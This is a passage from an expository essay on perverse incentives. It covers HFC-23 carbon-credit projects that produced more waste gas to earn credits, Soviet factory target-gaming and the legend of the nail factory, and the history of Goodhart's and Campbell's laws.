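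The cost of earning them was tiny. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a CDM credit peaked above €24 in 2008. For one tonne of refrigerant the sum is:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | 0.03 × 11,700 | 351 |
| Value at €24 a credit | 351 × €24 | €8,424 |
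| Cost of destruction | 351 × less than €1 | less than €351 |
| Profit on the waste gas | | more than €8,073 |

At the peak credit price, a plant could have given its refrigerant away and still made money, as long as the refrigerant cost less than about €8 a kilogram to produce. Even with credits at €5, the waste from making one tonne of refrigerant would have earned a profit of more than €1,400. *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that for certain waste gases the income from credits could exceed the whole cost of making the main product.

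The scheme was also an expensive way to deal with the gas. Carbon Pulse counts more than 540 million credits for 19 HFC-23 projects, about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued. Governments could have paid for all that destruction directly, at less than €1 per credit, for little more than half a billion euros.

### What the plants did

A plant owner can exploit such a scheme by making more refrigerant than customers want, or by running the process so that each tonne of refrigerant produces more waste. There is evidence that some plants exploited the scheme rather than just installing an incinerator and collecting the money.

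In developing countries, the clearest evidence comes from comparing the same plants at different times. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) uses data from registered projects and finds that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Changes in demand for refrigerant are unlikely to explain this, because they would have had to coincide with the crediting rules.

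In 2015 Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, and Anja Kollmuss published a study of Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both potent greenhouse gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names KCKK Polymer, in the Kirov region, and HaloPolymer among the producers. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised their output of the waste gases to unprecedented levels. Without the safeguards, they could earn more credits by producing more waste gas.

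Physics Today reports that at two or more of the plants the main product had not increased to match, so higher overall production can't fully explain the increase there. Three projects also changed their rules and their output in the same year.

In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," and added that they could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the criticism. The study had no internal memo or confession from a plant manager. But the owners had a large financial motive and direct control over the waste, and the waste rose once they could earn credits for more of it. This doesn't settle whether they broke any rule, since a plant can respond to a perverse incentive without committing fraud.

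### How destroying a gas could harm the climate

Even if the plants destroyed all of their extra HFC-23, the credits they earned for it raised total emissions. Each credit allowed its buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide, on the understanding that a plant had prevented a tonne elsewhere. A plant that made the gas only to destroy it had prevented nothing, so the buyer's tonne was an addition. Schneider told Carbon Pulse that anyone doing this "would essentially be damaging the climate for profit".

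In this respect the gas is a better example than the cobras. The Delhi story is a cobra effect only if the cobras were released, which is undocumented, but the credit scheme does harm even if the plant destroys all the gas.

It is difficult to say how much harm the waste gas projects did. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent real additional cuts, and that using them may have raised emissions by some 600 million tonnes. Those figures cover every kind of project, and waste gas accounts for only part of them.

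There is a serious argument that the CDM did less damage than its reputation suggests. Carbon Pulse's earlier article describes a study by RFF, an American research institute, which agreed that some plants had increased their refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set the baseline for their later credits. These plants then received too many credits, but others received fewer than their cuts deserved, and the study found that the two errors may have cancelled out. Because this finding is about the total, it doesn't contradict the evidence that individual plants made more gas when they were paid to destroy it. It also concerns developing countries, not Russia.

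Companies in the European Union had been using such credits to meet their own limits, and the EU acted before there was a final verdict. The European Commission adopted restrictions on industrial-gas credits in June 2011, and the EU stopped accepting credits for destroying HFC-23 in 2013. The delay gave plants a reason to earn as many credits as they could before then.

Of the three schemes, only the HFC-23 credits offer good evidence that people produced a harm in order to be paid for removing it, and that evidence is strongest for the Russian plants. Fort Benning's hunters may have helped to feed a growing population of pigs, but they put the food out to lure pigs and shoot them, not to raise them. Louisiana's hunters have mostly done what the state wanted. The chemical plants could produce more waste more easily than anyone could breed cobras or rats, because they already owned the equipment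 and did not have to catch, feed or hide anything.

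## The Soviet giant nail and the real factories behind the joke

Soviet factory managers, like the owners of the chemical plants, could exploit a badly chosen measure with the equipment they already had. The same machines and metal could make many products, and some counted far more towards the plan than others. There is good evidence that managers took advantage of this, but none of it concerns a giant nail, which began as a cartoon. The tiny nails that usually come first in the story go back to a few sentences in an American magazine.

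### The cartoon

Krokodil ("The Crocodile") was a Soviet satirical magazine founded in 1922. The most precise references to its nail cartoon place it on page 5 of the fifth issue for 1954, while another dates it only to about 1960. In the caption, a worker asks, "Who needs a nail like that?" The factory boss replies that this is a trifle and the main thing is that "we fulfilled the nail plan in one go".

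Neither speaker mentions tonnes, so to get the joke, readers had to know that planners measured output by weight and work out that one nail could therefore fulfil a plan. The caption names no factory, town or ministry.

Factory bosses were a permitted target of Soviet satire, so the joke was not a dissident one. *The ‘School for Laughter’* (Etty, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the magazine Krokodil, describes the magazine as one of the most popular publications in the country and its satire as state-sanctioned. It reproduces the draft of a 1947 cartoon with Stalin's handwritten alterations. *Konstruirovanie negativnogo imidzha «khoziaistvennika»* (Klinova and Trofimov, 2017), a statistical study of how Krokodil portrayed economic managers between 1953 and 1964, found that the magazine focused most on conduct that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and bureaucracy.

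The nail cartoon fits that pattern. It mocks the boss who boasts about his plan, and the caption leaves out the officials who decided how to measure nail output. The cartoon is good evidence that Soviet readers recognised the problem and that editors thought it was safe to laugh at.

### Small nails in Kuibyshev

The earliest known version with small nails appeared in the American magazine Newsweek in 1957. It concerns a nail factory at "Kubishev", evidently Kuibyshev, the city on the Volga now called Samara. The manager had a target for the number of nails and beat it by making only small ones. After a construction trust reported a shortage of large nails, the authorities changed the target from number to weight, and he switched entirely to large ones. He never made medium nails, because they helped with neither target.

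This is the closest the story comes to a named factory. The passage names the city but not the plant, manager or year, and gives no source. Newsweek's writer may have heard it from someone who knew the factory, or may have picked up a joke. Without more detail, it remains an allegation from the time.

Still, it is more believable than the story people tell now. The nails made in Kuibyshev are all usable, but builders need both small and large ones and can never get the right mixture.

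The cartoon's date is uncertain, so it is unclear whether the giant nail or the small nails came first. If Krokodil printed the cartoon in 1954, the giant nail came three years before the Kuibyshev story about small nails. If Krokodil printed it in about 1960, the small nails came first. In either case, they look like two separate stories that people later joined together, because Newsweek's version has no giant nail and the cartoon's caption has no small ones.

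### How the stories merged

Time's 1964 article *Russia* uses nails to explain how three kinds of target affect production. A factory whose target is set in millions of nails tends to make the smallest sizes, and one whose target is set by weight makes only big ones. If the target were in roubles, Russia would have "its first Solid Gold Nail Factory". The writer names no factory and introduces each case with "if", which shows that the passage is an explanation and not a report of real events.

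Myles J. Kelleher's book *Social Problems in a Free Society* presents the nail factory as a hypothetical. Kelleher writes that a factory judged only on the number of nails would make pin-like ones, while one judged on weight would make fewer, very heavy ones. He credits the single gigantic nail to Krokodil. Other tellers dropped the hypothetical and the credit. The economist Robert Heilbroner reportedly told the nail story in The New Yorker in September 1990, and by the time people were asking online whether the factory had existed, the usual version was about "a factory in the Soviet Union" that had made the tiny nails first and then the heavy ones.

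| Version | Target by number | Target by weight | Does the teller claim it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krokodil, 1954 or about 1960 | Not mentioned | One giant nail | No, it is a cartoon |
| Newsweek, 1957 | Only small nails | Only large nails | Yes, in Kuibyshev |
| Time, 1964 | Mostly the smallest sizes | Only big nails | No, it is hypothetical |
| Kelleher | Pin-like nails | Very heavy nails | No, it is hypothetical |
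| Usual modern version | Tiny, useless nails | One giant nail, or spikes of a pound each | Yes, somewhere in the Soviet Union |

The modern version combines the sequence of events from Newsweek with the absurd nail from Krokodil, but it no longer includes the name of the city, which was the only detail anyone could check.

Even descriptions of the cartoon have changed over time. Kelleher describes a proud manager and a nail hanging from a crane. In a memoir, the economist Paul Craig Roberts recalled two giant cranes and a manager receiving the Order of Lenin for exceeding his tonnage. Neither the medal nor the tonnage appears in the caption, though Roberts was right about what the joke implied.

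### From the plan to the manager's pay

In the Soviet economy, the party leadership set priorities, planners turned them into targets for ministries and regions, and these divided the targets among factories and farms. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009), a study of false accounting by Soviet managers, explains that the rewards and reputations of most managers and officials depended on how much they produced relative to the plan. A manager who reached 100 per cent could expect a bonus. Economists, including Granick (1978), call the figures on which the authorities judged a factory its "success indicators".

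The unit used for targets varied. According to Harrison, production targets were usually in roubles, at fixed prices, while the state set its purchases of crops and timber by weight or volume. But planners also used weight for many manufactured goods, and Time lists weight, value and number of units as the three usual choices.

An invented example shows why the choice mattered. Suppose a nail factory has 200 machine-hours a month and as much metal as it needs. It can spend the whole month on any one of four products, with these results:

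| Product | Pieces | Tonnes | Roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacks of 1 gram | 4,000,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Ordinary nails of 5 grams | 2,000,000 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Spikes of 100 grams | 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Brass-headed nails of 8 grams | 800,000 | 6.4 | 16,000 |

Builders want ordinary nails, so the planners set the target at what a month of making ordinary nails would yield. Whichever unit they use, the factory can meet the target in half a month by making something else. It can make tacks if the target is 2 million pieces, spikes if it is 10 tonnes, or brass-headed nails if it is 8,000 roubles.

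A manager doesn't have to be greedy to respond to this. If he makes ordinary nails, he needs all 200 hours, and a single broken machine will leave him short of the plan. If he makes spikes, he can meet the plan in half a month and has 100 hours left to cover breakdowns and late deliveries, or to exceed the plan and earn more.

A shortage of material can change which product best meets a factory's target. Kelleher describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of shoes for young boys, when men's shoes in a range of sizes would have been more useful. The factory's target counted pairs, and small shoes let it make more pairs from its allotted leather.

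Planners could avoid the problem by setting a separate target for each size of nail. They would then have to know how many of each size builders would need, and know the same about shoes, pipes, glass and everything else. In a market, prices convey some of this information. Soviet prices conveyed less of it because officials fixed them. Cliff adds in *Changes in Stalinist Russia* that factory directors spent much of their time and energy trying to influence the higher authorities' decisions.

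### Chandeliers and armchairs

The best-known complaint about such targets came from Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet government, in a speech to the Communist Party's Central Committee on 29 June 1959. Zaria Vostoka (1959), a party newspaper in Tbilisi, printed the speech on 2 July.

Khrushchev said factories had been making chandeliers to be heavy, not to be beautiful or to brighten people's homes. The authorities valued output by the tonne, so a factory received more for a heavier chandelier. The newspaper records laughter in the hall at this point. The factories fulfilled the plan by making chandeliers that weighed many poods (a pood is about 16 kilograms). "But who needs this plan," he asked, "for whom does it give light?" The more a factory exceeded its plan, the more copper it used, although iron or wood would often have done.

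He then turned to furniture, for which the target was set in roubles. A factory did better to make one massive armchair than several plain chairs, because the armchair was heavier and therefore more expensive, and the makers could add all sorts of extras to it. He said that everyone understood this and talked about it a great deal, but factories still favoured the armchairs.

A rouble target had this effect because it applied to gross output, the full value of the goods, including the materials the factory had bought. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plain chair contains 20 roubles' worth of materials and 30 of work, and an armchair 150 of materials and 50 of work. A factory can meet a target of 10,000 roubles with 200 chairs or 50 armchairs. The chairs take 6,000 roubles' worth of work, but the armchairs take only 2,500, because expensive timber and upholstery make up the other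 7,500.

Khrushchev also complained that planners set targets by weight for many engineering products, so machine frames were twice as heavy as they needed to be. This was the most wasteful of his three examples, because the country was short of metal and used these machines to make other goods.

The speech is strong evidence of how planners measured these goods, but weaker evidence of how far managers went to meet those measures. He had access to reports from all over the country and was admitting a fault in a system he led, so he had little reason to invent the rules about tonnes and roubles. But he was also trying to make his audience laugh. He named no chandelier factory and gave no weights, and "twice as heavy" sounds like an estimate.

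Khrushchev was much more specific about another distortion. A factory in Saratov was still making an outdated machine for cutting gears, although engineers had designed automated models in 1955 that were 50 per cent more productive. The old machine was easy to make, and switching to a new one would have meant resetting the production line. The regional authorities had paid the factory's staff several hundred thousand roubles in bonuses for exceeding the plan, including 21,000 to the director, whom Khrushchev named as Zakharov. By Harrison's wage figures, the director's bonus was around two years' average pay. The unit of measurement hardly mattered here, because any target for this month's output discourages a manager from stopping the line to make something better.

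### Steel, glass and paper

Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet Union, gave more examples in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977). He called it "notorious" that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick. He added that sheet glass had been too heavy when planners set its target in tons, and that paper had been too thick.

His *Economic History of the USSR* (1969) explains that a steel mill with a target in tonnes put its plan at risk if it accepted an order for thin sheet. A square metre of steel weighs about 7.85 kilograms at one millimetre thick and 15.7 kilograms at two. A mill can therefore roll 1,000 tonnes into about 127,000 square metres of the thinner sheet or 64,000 of the thicker. A customer who needs to cover an area gets half as much coverage from the same weight of thicker sheet, but the mill has less rolling to do for each tonne it reports.

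Nove applied the same reasoning to road transport, where the target was set in ton-kilometres (the weight of the load multiplied by the distance) and lorries made useless journeys to reach it. These journeys are closer to the pure waste of the nail story than the thick steel sheets are, because the sheets were still usable.

Nove openly called his cases "semi-anecdotal". In one of them, he cites Khrushchev's speech from the newspaper Pravda as a complaint about over-large sofas, but the word in Zaria Vostoka is *kreslo*, an armchair. The slip is harmless, but it shows that even a careful scholar can alter a detail in a story he has looked up.

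Another book, *Planning Problems in the USSR*, describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its target was set by weight. This case combines the problems in two of Khrushchev's examples, the heavy machine frames and the outdated gear-cutter.

These cases make the giant nail unnecessary as evidence and show how much the story exaggerates. The factories made steel, glass and chandeliers that were too thick, too heavy or too elaborate, but customers used them because there was nothing else.

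### Goods that did not exist

A manager who could not fulfil the plan by choosing the right product could lie instead. Russians called the fictional goods he added to his report *pripiski*, or "add-ons". People often group both practices together as examples of Soviet factories cheating their targets, but the chandelier makers did exactly what the plan required and could report it truthfully. A manager who reported chandeliers he had not made was committing a crime.

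*Factory and manager in the USSR* (Berliner, 1957) drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. As Harrison summarises them, they distinguished between degrees of lying. Managers rarely risked taking a figure "out of the air", which was "a great crime", but they often "borrowed" output from the following month or "prolonged the day" by counting what they finished after the deadline.

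Harrison was able to test such claims against Soviet files that had been secret when Berliner wrote. The party had an agency that investigated wrongdoing by its members, and between 1943 and 1962 it reported on 101 cases of false accounting and considered 88 of them proven. Four methods account for most of the cases in which the report describes one:

| Method | Proven cases | What existed |
|---|---|---|
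| Reporting unfinished work as finished | 22 | Goods that the factory would complete later |
| Selling the state goods bought back from its own stocks or from the public | 13 | Real goods, which the state paid for twice |
| Obtaining a receipt for goods not yet delivered | 12 | Sometimes a crop in the field, sometimes nothing |
| Passing off inferior or incomplete goods | 12 | Goods of a worse kind than the report claimed |

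In another 33 cases the method is not specified. The most frequent method was the one that Berliner's informants had called borrowing.

A tank factory in the Urals shows how borrowing worked. On 31 August 1943 its director, Moroz, told Moscow that the factory had fulfilled the month's plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The regional party secretary for the tank industry gave Moroz until 5 October to complete it, and on 2 October Moroz reported that the factory had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the plan. The minister congratulated the factory and awarded it third prize in a national competition. The workers were indignant because they knew they had not earned it. They completed the September plan on 15 October.

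So the factory was a fortnight late in both months. It produced 56 per cent of a month's plan in the second half of September and the remaining 44 per cent in the first half of October, which was about the rate the plan required. The lie hid a single delay that the factory carried forward from month to month, and the factory did eventually build every tank.

In agriculture, farms could get credit for goods they never delivered. In the autumn of 1960 the western Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of its potato target, and the Ukrainian government let farms make up the difference with certificates promising delivery in spring. In Ovruch, local leaders issued receipts for 2,000 tons at 340 roubles a ton, and the farms received 680,000 roubles. By spring people on the farms had consumed the potatoes. For failing to deliver, the farms had to pay the retail price of 700 roubles a ton, or 1.4 million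 roubles. They lost 720,000 roubles overall, while the certificates made the results for 1960 look better than they were.

Housing in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, was a case somewhere between false reporting and making the wrong product, because the buildings existed but families could not live in them. In the last days of December 1960, the city's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although they lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some had no roofs. The city had spent 11 million roubles repairing the new housing of 1959 and 16 million on that of 1958. More than half of the annual plan appeared in the figures for December, which might have passed for a great final effort if investigators had not visited the buildings.

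Soviet writers called such a rush of work before a deadline *shturmovshchina*, or "storming". Harrison raises the possibility that storming was partly a fiction, and that managers blamed their workers for an uneven pace when they were really counting the next month's output early. He does not settle the question.

His study is not evidence for the nail story. He says it covers statements that a witness could have shown to be false, and leaves out the manipulation of qualities that nobody could easily check. A director who made a giant nail and reported its weight correctly would therefore have fallen outside the study.

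### How common was it?

Nobody knows what share of Soviet output was too heavy, too expensive or too small. Most of the published examples come from speeches and newspapers, and Harrison points out that censors let such reports through when they served policy. If many articles about heavy chandeliers appeared in one year, the leadership may have wanted to save copper that year. Emigrants could speak more freely, but the authorities let only low-level staff leave, and many of them were recalling events from long before.

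The secret files don't have these faults, but they have others. In July 1946 the government ordered a campaign against false accounting, and over four months the courts heard 129 cases and convicted 242 of the 249 accused, sentencing four to death. The punishments were severe, but 129 cases is a small number for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. By the following June the justice minister of the Russian republic was asking to stop sending monthly reports because there was so little to put in them. The party's investigations peaked in 1943, around 1952 and in 1960, and fell almost to nothing after each peak. The investigators had probably moved on to something else, since it is hard to believe that managers became honest between peaks.

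The falsehoods in the party cases were also larger than those emigrants described. Former managers told researchers that they falsified only small amounts, because large ones were dangerous. In the 29 party cases with a figure, the median falsehood was 16 per cent of the plan, probably because bigger lies were easier to catch and more worth pursuing. Harrison concludes that undetected cheating was pervasive but small in scale.

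For estimates of the whole economy's growth, the trend in cheating may matter more than its level. In 1956 Nove proposed what economists came to call the law of equal cheating. He saw no reason to think managers falsified more in one year than in another, so false reports would raise recorded output but not its rate of growth. If true output rises from 100 to 120 and managers overstate it by 10 per cent in both years, recorded output rises from 110 to 132, and growth is 20 per cent either way.

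Stephen Shenfield objected in 1983 that managers would lie more when the plan was harder to meet. If true output rose from 100 to 120, and managers overstated it by 5 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, the record would show 105 and 132, which is growth of almost 26 per cent instead of 20. The rises and falls in false reporting recorded in the party's files cannot settle the disagreement, because they depend on how closely investigators looked as well as on what managers did. Neither argument covers thick steel, which counted in full as output because it had actually been produced.

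### What the planners tried and what the factories made

Soviet leaders themselves made these complaints, and the authorities kept changing the rules, although the joke suggests that planners were too stupid to notice the problem. In Newsweek's story, the authorities replace the target once it has caused a shortage. Nove's remark that glass was too heavy "when it was planned in tons" implies that they later planned it some other way. Khrushchev ended his passage on chandeliers and armchairs by calling for new conditions that would push people towards better designs. In 1965 the government made gross output a less important target and told enterprises to aim for sales and profit.

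They also tried inspection on an enormous scale. Cliff's *Russia*, a Marxist critique of the Soviet system, quotes a manager who complained that various authorities had inspected his plant eight times in five months of 1940. In 1957 Khrushchev counted about 50,000 controllers and inspectors in the factories that made vehicles and farm machinery. Inspectors might catch a manager who reported a tank he had not finished, but they were no help with a chandelier whose weight the factory had reported accurately.

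Meanwhile Soviet industry grew very fast. According to Cliff, steel output rose by 818 per cent between 1929 and 1955 and coal by 878 per cent. These two figures should be treated with caution because they are in tonnes, and a tonne of needlessly thick sheet counts as much as a tonne of good sheet. Electricity is a better test because it isn't measured by weight. Its output rose by 2,645 per cent, against 441 per cent in the United States, which started from a much higher level. The day before Khrushchev mocked the chandeliers, a Soviet Tu-114 airliner had flown nonstop from Moscow to New York in 11 hours and 6 minutes.

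Soviet industry used a great many people to achieve this. By Cliff's preferred estimate, a Soviet industrial worker produced about 40 per cent as much as an American one in the late 1930s, and the gap was no smaller in 1950. He does not blame poor equipment, since Soviet plants were new and large. One cause he stresses is that ministries and factories made their own small parts because they did not trust each other to deliver. This had nothing to do with targets set in tonnes or roubles. A bolt that cost 10 kopeks from a specialised plant cost 1 rouble 40 kopeks from a customer's own workshop, and a tonne of such bolts took 2,000 kilograms of metal instead of 1,100.

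This is also the background to the best-documented Soviet complaint about nails. In the speech that Zaria Vostoka printed, before the passage about chandeliers, Khrushchev said it could not be considered normal that blacksmiths on collective farms had to make their own horseshoe nails. He proposed that each region set up a specialised factory for bolts, nuts, rivets and other fastenings. He did not mention whether anyone measured nails by number or by weight.

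## Who wrote "When a measure becomes a target"

Modern writers often treat the Soviet chandeliers and nails as cases of Goodhart's law, which they quote in its now-standard wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist, published that sentence in a 1997 article about universities. Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, is worded differently and is about the British money supply.

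### An aside in Sydney

In 1975 Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney about four difficult years of British monetary policy. The conference volume includes his paper, Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, in which he mentioned "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

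Goodhart named the law after himself without arguing for it. The blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), which takes the wording from a 2003 study by the economists Chrystal and Mizen, quotes the sentence as beginning "Ignoring Goodhart's law", so he apparently mentioned the law only to set it aside. The post credits the remark to a different paper that Goodhart published in the same year. Goodhart himself refers readers to his 1984 book, which reprints the Sydney paper as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*.

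### The link between interest rates and money

Economists at the Bank of England wanted to know how much money people would choose to hold at a given level of income, prices and interest rates. Their two main measures were M1, or narrow money, which was mostly cash and current accounts, and M3, or broad money, which also included deposits that earned interest. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, officials could control the amount of money by changing interest rates.

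Graham Hacche, a Bank economist, gives a typical equation in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which he fitted to data from the end of 1963 to the autumn of 1971:

ln M = constant + 0.162 ln Y + 0.359 ln P − 0.513 ln(1 + r) + 0.641 ln M₋₁

Here M is M3, Y is total spending adjusted for inflation, P is the price level, r is a three-month interest rate, M₋₁ is M3 in the previous quarter and ln is the natural logarithm. If the interest rate rises from 7 to 8 per cent, M3 falls by about 0.5 per cent in the same quarter. Each quarter's M3 also affects the next quarter's, so the full effect is nearly 2.8 times as large, or about 1.3 per cent.

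Even on paper, a rise in interest rates from 7 to 17 per cent would eventually have reduced M3 by only about 12 per cent. In February 1971 Goodhart warned colleagues that controlling money closely in any one quarter would take "really violent interest rate variations", though he thought smaller changes could work over a longer period. He quotes the warning in a memoir of the episode, *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014).

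### What the equation left out

Until September 1971 the big high-street banks ran a cartel with official support. They all paid interest on deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate, and they fixed their lending rates too. The spread, the gap between what a bank charged for loans and what it paid on deposits, therefore stayed the same for years. Because it never changed, the economists couldn't estimate its effect and left it out.

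An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose that the amount of money people hold, in billions of pounds, really depends on the spread as well:

money = 4 + 0.5 × income − 0.5 × interest rate − 2 × spread

While the spread stays at 2 points, the last term equals −4 and cancels the 4 at the start. An economist who studies the records will find that money = 0.5 × income − 0.5 × interest rate, and this will fit perfectly. With income at £50 billion, the two equations give these results:

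| Situation | Interest rate (%) | Spread (points) | Money predicted from the records (£bn) | Money people really hold (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 6 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Cartel, higher interest rate | 8 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| No cartel, narrower spread | 8 | 1 | 21 | 23 |
| No cartel, no spread | 8 | 0 | 21 | 25 |

Officials who want to reduce the money supply from £22 billion to £21 billion raise the interest rate to 8 per cent, because that has always worked. But if the banks close the spread in the meantime, the money supply rises to £25 billion.

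Something like this happened after the 1971 reform, which the Bank called Competition and Credit Control. It abolished the cartel and the official ceilings on lending, and left officials relying mainly on interest rates. The banks then competed for market share by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap. Hacche explains that a sharp rise in market rates could itself narrow the spread, because the banks raised the rates they paid on large deposits faster than the rates they charged borrowers.

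At times the spread became negative. A company that could borrow £1 million at 9 per cent and deposit it at 10 per cent made £10,000 a year, and the transaction added £1 million to M3. Bankers called this the "merry-go-round". Officials tried to limit banks' funds by ordering them to place "special deposits" with the Bank of England, but Goodhart writes that this narrowed the spread further. The remedy made the problem worse, so it was a cobra effect in Siebert's sense, though on a small scale.

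Between the autumn of 1971 and early 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent. Hacche used his equation to forecast M3 for each of the ten quarters after the reform. The forecast was too low in nine of them, and in eight the error was too large to attribute to chance. His equation for M1 failed that test in only two quarters.

### Was M3 a target?

The reform gave interest rates a bigger part in controlling money, and it also freed the banks to compete by abolishing their cartel. Ending the cartel would probably have upset the equation for M3 even if officials had then ignored M3. Hacche points out that Canada ended a similar cartel in 1967 and that its money totals then behaved in much the same way. The usual summary, that the Bank used M3 for control and M3 then stopped working, is therefore only partly right.

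In 1971 Goodhart called M3 the "official index" of money, but Hacche describes such totals as indicators that helped officials form policy, not as something they controlled directly. West Germany pioneered published targets for money only in late 1974, after the British equation had failed. Officials also put little pressure on the link. *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money targets, explains that raising interest rates became politically unacceptable.

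Nobody was gaming the number, either. The banks wanted more business, and a higher M3 was a side effect. The Bank of England didn't reward them for it, so they were unlike a Hanoi rat-catcher or a Soviet factory manager.

In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart offers a broader basis for the law. He recalls that in the early 1970s central banks chose targets from several measures of money, generally taking the one with the steadiest past link to national income. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to have failed worst. If he is right, this is better evidence for the law than the British episode alone, but the entry contains no figures.

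Some decline was likely anyway, because the measure with the best past record usually owes part of that record to luck and will tend to do less well afterwards even if nobody reacts to it. But luck cannot explain why the chosen measures would have done worse than all the others, and that is the part of Goodhart's recollection that most needs supporting figures.

### From the Bank of England to the examination hall

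The law was in general reference books by 1990, when Pears Cyclopaedia explained that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, a British scholar of accounting, applied it well beyond finance in a chapter on the history of accountability. He stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called it one of the overriding laws of the age.

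Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* appeared the next year, in 1997. It is about the spread of auditing in British universities, which she argues can damage the work it is meant to check. She traces this auditing back to examinations. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her account of a proposal in 1792 to mark every answer with a number, so that examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". People could set targets for performance once they could measure it.

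The famous sentence is on page 308. Strathern then gives the example of a 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. She writes that the more that people expect a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another. If 30 students in 100 get a 2.1 or better, that result places a student in roughly the top third, but if 90 do, which can happen without any cheating, it mainly shows that a student isn't in the bottom ten.

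Strathern gives the sentence without quotation marks or a page reference to Hoskin. Two sentences later she writes that Hoskin "describes this as 'Goodhart's law'", which credits him with the name and, by implication, the idea. The wording is close to Hoskin's but seems to be her own. Her references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart, so she may have known the law only through Hoskin.

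This history was online within a few years. The Cambridge scientist Michael McIntyre wrote on a web page (McIntyre 2000) that Strathern, "following Hoskin", had restated Goodhart's law "more succinctly and more generally". He had also posted the transcript of a BBC radio programme on the audit culture, under the title *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*.

### How people misquote the law

The most common mistake is to attribute the sentence to Goodhart. *When not to measure*, published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, dates the sentence to the 1970s. The same passage warns that people wrongly attribute a popular line about counting to Einstein.

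*Building less-flawed metrics* credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern but calls her "Mary". The paper describes her sentence as a paraphrase of both Goodhart and Donald Campbell, an American social scientist with a similar law. Her own reference list includes neither of them.

Some writers change Goodhart's words. A chapter in *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) puts a different sentence in quotation marks and cites page 96 of his 1984 book, the page McIntyre gives for Goodhart's statement of the law. In the chapter's version, a government relies on a regularity and "that regularity will collapse". When Goodhart quotes himself, he doesn't mention a government and says only that the regularity "will tend to collapse".

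Others attribute the effect to measurement itself. The psychologist Adam Parker's glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, gives Strathern's page number correctly but defines the law as the observation that "measuring something inherently changes user behaviour". McIntyre similarly compares the law to quantum physics, where measuring a system disturbs it. Goodhart's condition was pressure for control, which a central bank does not apply by merely counting deposits.

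*Big data*, an article by the British think tank Radix UK, alters the story. It describes bankers who worked harder, or interpreted their work a little differently, to please their superiors and meet the target. That would fit the Soviet tank factory in the Urals, but Goodhart's memoir describes banks competing for customers. The popular form of the law has apparently changed how people remember the events behind it.

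### Campbell's earlier claim

In 2018 the researcher Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* that Campbell deserves priority over Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. *Building less-flawed metrics* agrees that Campbell seems to have found the idea first.

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969), an article on how governments could test their own policies, warns that when officials start to use their records publicly as social indicators, "politically motivated changes in record keeping" will follow. It adds that people will tend to make the indicators "the goal of social action" rather than the underlying problems.

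Campbell's example came from Chicago, where reported petty thefts rose sharply after Orlando Wilson reorganised the police. Wilson had predicted the increase because he was also reforming the record-keeping. Campbell thought Wilson had no choice, because under the old system resentful patrolmen could have embarrassed him with a "crime wave" by recording all the complaints they used to leave out. The murder figures hardly changed, and Campbell noted that some measures are easier to distort than others.

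Campbell stated his law fully in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart's talk, though that version may not have included the law.

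The paper, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (2011), also comes very close to the standard wording. Campbell writes that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education as well. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, schools had paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying everyone had agreed to define the goal as better scores on that test.

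Campbell then uses Soviet factories, including the nail factory, to show that the problem may be universal. He cites Berliner and an earlier book by Granick for the Soviet evidence in general, but gives no specific source for the nail factory example.

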